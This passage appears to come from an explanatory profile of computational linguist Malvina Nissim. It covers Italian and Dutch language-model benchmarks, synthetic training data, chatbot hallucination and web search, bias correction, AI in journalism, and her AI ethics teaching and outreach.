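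The questions come largely from a public website, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. They also cover many subjects that are the same in any country. The four models averaged 75% on general culture, including history and geography, and 44% on logic and mathematics. *ITALIC* (2025) presents an independent test that focuses more on Italian language and culture, with 10,000 questions from public tests. Seveso, Potertì and colleagues ran 17 models on it and also report limitations.

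Crosswords make it harder to succeed with general knowledge alone. *Cruciverb-IT at EVALITA 2026* (Ciaccio, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), which Nissim co-authored, describes a competition in which five teams built programs to solve Italian crosswords. One clue, *Producono con procedimenti lenti*, seems to ask who produces things "with slow procedures", but *lenti* also means "lenses", and the answer is *ottici*, "opticians".

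The best program combined the large model GLM 4.6 with a search through similar clues, and its first answer was right for 69% of the clues. It beat an Italian model about 6,000 times smaller by only 11 percentage points. Many of the clues that no program solved depended on cultural knowledge, such as films and quotations, or were too vague to have a single answer outside a grid.

The small Italian model, helped by a program that checked that crossing words fitted, came first at solving whole grids. It filled in 92% of the letters correctly but completed only 34% of the grids. It solved all ten of the smallest grids, which had five squares on each side, and none with eleven or more. The team behind the GLM 4.6 program did not enter this part, so the result doesn't show whether a small Italian model beats a large general one. The organisers did not compare the results with those of human solvers.

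### Is it better to reuse a model or build one?

Nissim says, in fairly general terms, that developers need to be aware that the data under-represent some languages. Her papers don't show a clear preference for reusing English models. With four co-authors, she also produced GePpeTto, an Italian model trained from scratch, which came out in the same year as the one recycled from English.

The reasons for reuse are mainly practical. It lets a university with a modest budget have a working model in its own language, and it wastes less electricity. But the recycled GPT-2 needed 13 or 14 gigabytes of text and eight powerful graphics processors, and many languages, unlike Italian and Dutch, don't have that much text. The method also relied on similarities between European languages, and the experiment did not include a distant language such as Turkish.

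Multilingual models have since made this choice less pressing for Italian. In *A Gentle Push Funziona Benissimo*, Scalena, Fersini and Nissim (2024) remark that models now do well in Italian even without explicit training in it. They improved the Italian of existing models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran. The adjusted models matched or beat models with extra Italian training. A developer can now start from a model that already writes Italian, and has to decide whether further work on it is worthwhile.

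Smaller languages have gained less. In *mCoT*, Lai and Nissim (2024) compared mathematical reasoning in eleven languages and found that existing open models did especially badly in languages with fewer resources. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions in all eleven, and its answers became much more consistent across languages. This suggests that suitable training data can narrow the gap without a much larger model.

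The risk of importing English norms is harder to measure. The masculine *distribuito* is plausibly an effect of English grammar, and translated test questions could hide other cases by rewarding a model for English assumptions. But Minerva, with half its training text in Italian, also referred to Nunzia Catalfo with the masculine *il nuovo Ministro*. Training a model on more Italian can improve its Italian grammar, but can also pass on the habits of Italians who write about ministers as men. In 2025, Nissim asked "whose language?" a model has learned. For a woman who is a minister, it matters as much which Italian speakers the model learned from as whether it learned from Italian or English.

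## What does she think the public should know about large language models?

Nissim's main point to people outside her field is that large language models generate language and should not be treated as a store of knowledge. She made this argument to unibz in Bolzano in November 2024. A model's training texts, such as Wikipedia articles, contain facts, but the model learns from them how to produce language word by word and acquires knowledge "only as a by-product". If a news item appears many times in the training data, the model assigns a high probability to the words that report it. Nissim concluded that people should not use models in place of a Google search, "because they make things up".

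The errors are hard to spot because the wording of an answer doesn't show how much training data supports it. Suppose a thousand training sentences name the capital of Australia, and 950 of them have "Canberra". The model will nearly always complete such a sentence correctly. Suppose also that only one sentence gives the year a certain village got its first school. Because the model was trained on thousands of sentences about schools opening, it can supply a plausible year just as fluently.

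Nissim had co-written a longer version of the argument a year earlier. In it, Caselli and colleagues told Italian readers that ChatGPT is not a database, a search engine or an oracle. They wrote that everything it produces is "invented", though it may well be true for reasons of probability. It has only a probabilistic substitute for a formal notion of truth, so it cannot check a statement before producing it, and it may support a false one with references that don't exist. They made an exception for Google's Bard and the new version of Bing, which already combined language models with search, and they expected more systems to do so. Nissim left this exception out in Bolzano.

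### Does the warning hold now that chatbots search the web?

Many chatbots now consult the web, and Nissim has adjusted her explanation. In *Puzzled By ChatGPT?*, Padovani and Nissim (2026) present a jigsaw puzzle about chatbots with explanatory cards. On the card headed "ChatGPT is not a database", they explain that the model itself still cannot look anything up, but that it can now open a browser and search outside itself. They add that the answer it finds online may not match the one it would have predicted.

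This is better advice than the 2024 version. When an answer includes a link, readers can open the page and check whether it supports the answer. They should assume that an answer without a link may come from the model's parameters alone.

Developers can also make a chatbot err less often. In 2023, Caselli and colleagues noted that the paid version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4, no longer made many of the mistakes that people had reported. They attributed this partly to OpenAI's heavy use of human annotators to revise the answers, and objected that such manual work makes it hard to judge the underlying neural network.

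Users have little reason to care whether the improvement came from the network or the annotators. Making things up seems to be a problem developers can reduce rather than a fixed property of chatbots. This shifts responsibility for acting on Nissim's warning toward developers, who can prevent errors for millions of people at once.

In *Explaining Generative AI*, AILC's announcement of a panel at its 2026 conference, Nissim's colleagues in Italy ask how researchers can describe these systems without treating them as human or making them sound too simple. "They make things up" oversimplifies. It was useful advice in 2024, but anyone who takes it literally today will expect too little of a chatbot that searches the web and links to what it finds.

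### Artificial Dutch

Nissim also wants people to ask what kind of language the models have learned. *Are Language Models Models of Language?* (Nissim, 2025) traces how developers make chatbots for Dutch and Italian. It is a set of slides for her plenary lecture at the Grote Taaldag, a Dutch linguistics conference, and she warns in an opening note that people could misunderstand the slides without the talk. She also stresses that she values the work of Bram Vanroy, whose Dutch models are her main example.

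One of them, GEITje 7B Ultra, was built by training Mistral, a general model, further on Dutch text. It then learned to hold conversations from examples that OpenAI's models had written or translated. GPT-4 Turbo generated about 85% of them outright. Nissim shows some of the translated ones. In one, a Dutch shopping list for four adults starts with "4 gallon melk", though Dutch shops sell milk by the litre. In another, a customer who walks into a café at 7:30 on a Saturday morning will probably want bacon and eggs, and possibly a bloody mary. A third gives "fromc" as an anagram of "conform", though it is two letters short.

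By the standard Nissim applied to the analogy papers, a reader should also know how typical these funny examples are. They come from a collection that, according to her own table, supplied under 3% of GEITje's training conversations. The larger part of those conversations, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote directly in Dutch, may well contain fewer such slips.

The tests have the same problem. Developers often use a Dutch translation of SQuAD, an English set of questions about short passages. One question about a Beyoncé passage is still mostly in English. Another asks which famous *oriëntatiepunt* she saw in China. The word means something to navigate by, and the English evidently had "landmark". Nissim says with some exasperation that researchers take English models, train them on artificial Dutch derived from artificial English, and then test them on mostly artificial Dutch or ask people how natural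 the text feels. She later insisted on tests written in Italian, which would avoid this problem.

The slides then turn to bias. She recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini, designed to avoid showing only white men, produced pictures of George Washington as Black and the pope as an Asian woman. She calls attempts to strip models of what people dislike "pointless", "silly" and "actually unfair", because language is too complex for them to work and they might harm representation. She adds that they may be well intended. This is more provocative than her 2022 interview with te Winkel, in which she said that reducing prejudice was possible, though hard. The change of emphasis is considerable, though she may have softened the slides when she spoke.

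She says people should choose between two kinds of model. If they want "language-lookalike models", which are useful but lack some core properties of language, they should build those, test them for that purpose and settle who decides what to remove. If they want models that represent language as it is, they should build those and "not get upset" at the output. This makes good sense for research, since a linguist who studies insults needs a model that has learned them. It helps less with a public chatbot, which has to recognise a slur to answer a question about it but should not direct one at the person asking. One company's overcorrection also does not show that every correction fails.

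*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) draws a similar division through two invented characters. Norm looks for the rules underlying human language, while Claudette just wants a machine that talks and understands, however it does so. Only Claudette could be content with a lookalike. Nissim is closer to Norm, since she predicted in Bolzano that academics will study the models "as a product of natural language".

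Mark Dingemanse (2025), who had just stepped down as chair of the Dutch linguistics society AVT, praised the lecture in *Pleidooi voor nutteloze beschaving* ("A plea for useless civilisation") as a critical look at the hype of the moment and a clear analysis of what follows from modelling language as text. But in the slides, Nissim is at least as hard on researchers as on the models, and the subject of nearly every complaint is "we".

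She also discussed language models, bias and education in an episode of the University of Groningen podcast In de Wetenschap (2025), released the day before the lecture.

### Convenience and freedom

In her essay for World Press Freedom Day, which the University of Groningen published on 1 May 2025, Nissim raises the question of whose language is being used in journalism. Reporters work under time pressure for modest pay, and a chatbot can turn a few notes into a complete, flawless article in seconds. She worries that a "better" model may give them "more of the same", and that writers who rely on it may lose the habit of choosing their own words or taking a strong position. She asks whether people would trade freedom of thought for convenience.

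She raises the dullness as a possibility and doesn't measure it. Her one example is the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*, which published a daily section written with AI for a month. Readers received it well. The editor, Claudio Cerasa, told Reuters that the model's lack of critical thinking was a handicap, which is a different fault from dull prose.

If everyone writes with the same standard model, their texts may grow alike. Personalised models that write exactly as their users do would preserve the variety, but readers could no longer tell whether a person wrote the text. Nissim asks whether dull, recognisably synthetic language might be preferable, but doesn't answer. She has a stake in the question because her research includes personalised dialogue and translation.

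She sees three challenges. People have to decide what they want to hand over to AI and what to leave entirely to humans. Humans have to stay involved throughout development. And everyone needs to know something about how the technology works and what its limits are. She concludes that people can be sure of their freedom only if they understand the technology and humans stay in control of it.

"Only" is too strong, as Nissim's own account of journalism shows. A reporter may understand language models perfectly and still use one for every article because the editor wants ten a day. Better pay or a union agreement would do more for that reporter's freedom than another lesson on AI. Competition matters too. If every newsroom rents the same model, one company's idea of good prose will shape them all, and even a journalist who recognises the problem will have no alternative.

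Human control is no guarantee either, because censors are human. The essay opens with journalists under dictatorships, and it takes law that courts can enforce to protect a journalist from a government. In *Intelligenza artificiale generativa, linguistica e sfide etiche*, Neri (2025) also asks for close human oversight of language models, to prevent manipulation and systematic discrimination. But she places it alongside the EU's AI Act, which she regards as a first attempt at regulation.

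Nissim could reply that laws are a form of human control. This broader reading makes her claim easier to accept and more consistent with the 2023 essay, in which she and her co-authors called for public institutions to intervene, but it tells a government or a newspaper much less about what to do. She is more convincing about the part of freedom that no law can secure, since a law requiring newspapers to label synthetic text can't make anyone care about finding their own phrase.

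### Catastrophic risk and a pause

Nissim has said very little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest she comes is a remark in the 2023 essay by Caselli and colleagues. They reject what the philosopher John Searle called "Strong AI", the view that a computer program can have a mind or consciousness as humans do. They argue that models like ChatGPT produce the kind of output a person would, but by completely different means, and that recognising this should help people see that certain apocalyptic warnings are sometimes forced and specious. The dangers they take seriously include the effects on jobs, large-scale disinformation, coordinated abuse of vulnerable groups and the environmental impact of training.

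The argument is a weak reply to people who fear catastrophe, because most of their scenarios don't require a mind. A program that can break into a power grid is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. The four were also judging the models of 2023, and later ones can do much more.

Her clearest published position on regulation remains the call for national and supranational institutions to act. She doesn't seem to have taken a public position on a pause in AI development. Her remark that ethical issues should not leave researchers "frozen" was about how they should conduct their own work, so it probably doesn't reflect a view on a pause.

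### Teaching by making others teach

AI literacy means understanding enough about how AI systems work, and where they fail, to use them with judgment. Padovani and Nissim describe spreading it as a "moral imperative", especially for people who work in language technology. Nissim has put a good deal of effort into this, much of it through an ethics course that has run at Groningen since 2021/2022. She has also taught versions of the course in Pavia and Turin.

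Nissim and colleagues describe the course in *Practising responsibility*. It lasts six weeks, with a two-hour lecture and a two-hour practical session in each:

1. current debates on ethics in NLP, and the values and social effects of AI research
2. problems specific to language, and ethical practice in the ACL
3. bias, including how to measure and reduce it, and whether the methods work beyond English
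4. applications, including sensational reporting and "dual use", where a technology can serve both good and harmful ends
5. data, including who owns them, who labels them and how to document them
6. how researchers evaluate systems and report the results, including the race for the top of a ranking

In one lecture, a student types out what people in the room are saying. The class then discusses whether the transcript is data, and if so, whether it belongs to the speakers, the typist or the teachers who asked for it. Students notice that the typist has added line breaks and exclamation marks, has chosen how to spell words, and may have missed some of what people said. A dataset of billions of words contains the same kinds of choices, but nobody can see them being made. In another exercise, students label the emotions in texts and see whether they agree. The "correct" answers in a benchmark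 often come from people labelling texts in this way.

The final project has changed several times. In the first year, groups of students interviewed senior researchers, most of them on the ACL's ethics committee. One group planned to ask whether stricter ethics rules would make researchers avoid controversial subjects. The group noted that Nissim had said after a lecture that she feared this might increasingly become an issue. She later said something similar in Bolzano.

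After the release of ChatGPT, the teachers sent students into secondary schools around Groningen to give 30- to 40-minute presentations. The idea was that people learn a subject better when they have to teach it. Each group first rehearsed in front of the class so that the teachers could correct mistakes, and the teachers attended every school visit. In 2024/2025 the students made materials that others could reuse. Three groups independently invented card games. In one, *Debatable*, players argue for positions they may not hold, then vote on who was most convincing. Others made a website where visitors build a chatbot on a limited budget, a leaflet for people in care homes, and a Dutch picture book about a nine-year-old girl and the chatbot on her tablet.

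Nissim did similar work in Italy well before ChatGPT. From 2019 she coordinated workshops for schools and science festivals on behalf of AILC, though she credits Ludovica Pannitto as the main person behind them. They included a 90-minute session in Bergamo for pupils aged 13 and over, and a 45-minute one called "Il linguaggio di Siri" ("Siri's language"). In 2021 she and Rachele Sprugnoli coordinated a workshop on Dante that combined computational linguistics with digital humanities.

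The jigsaw puzzle is aimed at adults as well. Padovani and Nissim brought together computational linguists and people from fields such as journalism and law to talk for about four hours, while the artist Maaike Hartjes made about fifty sketches of what she heard. The team turned 31 of them into cards with explanations on the back, and Hartjes combined 16 into the puzzle's picture. The puzzle comes in versions of 200 to 1,000 pieces.

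### Do people learn anything from it?

There is little evidence yet of how well the course works. Nissim and colleagues call it a great success, citing students' work and comments. One student claimed to have learned more from preparing a school presentation than in three years of the degree. But the printed testimonials come from reflections that students had to hand in for assessment, and students are unlikely to criticise a course in work its teachers will grade. The teachers did not test what the students knew before and after, or what the school pupils remembered. The games and leaflets do show that students could explain the subject to outsiders, which was one of the course's aims.

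The public first tried the puzzle in late 2025 at the European Researchers' Night, an annual science event. School classes came first and the general public later, working at two tables with 200-piece versions. Padovani and Nissim collected no structured data, but they report that the reception was very positive and that about ten people wanted to buy a copy. They also noticed that the cards were important in helping people understand the drawings, so the puzzle may be better at starting a conversation than at explaining things by itself.

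In a larger evaluation now under way, groups of three to ten people do the puzzle together, then each fill in a questionnaire about how much they enjoyed it and how well they feel they understand generative AI. People can feel better informed without understanding more, and the description mentions neither a test beforehand nor a comparison group. A better test would be to show people a set of chatbot answers, some of them invented, and see whether those who had done the puzzle were any better at deciding which ones to check.
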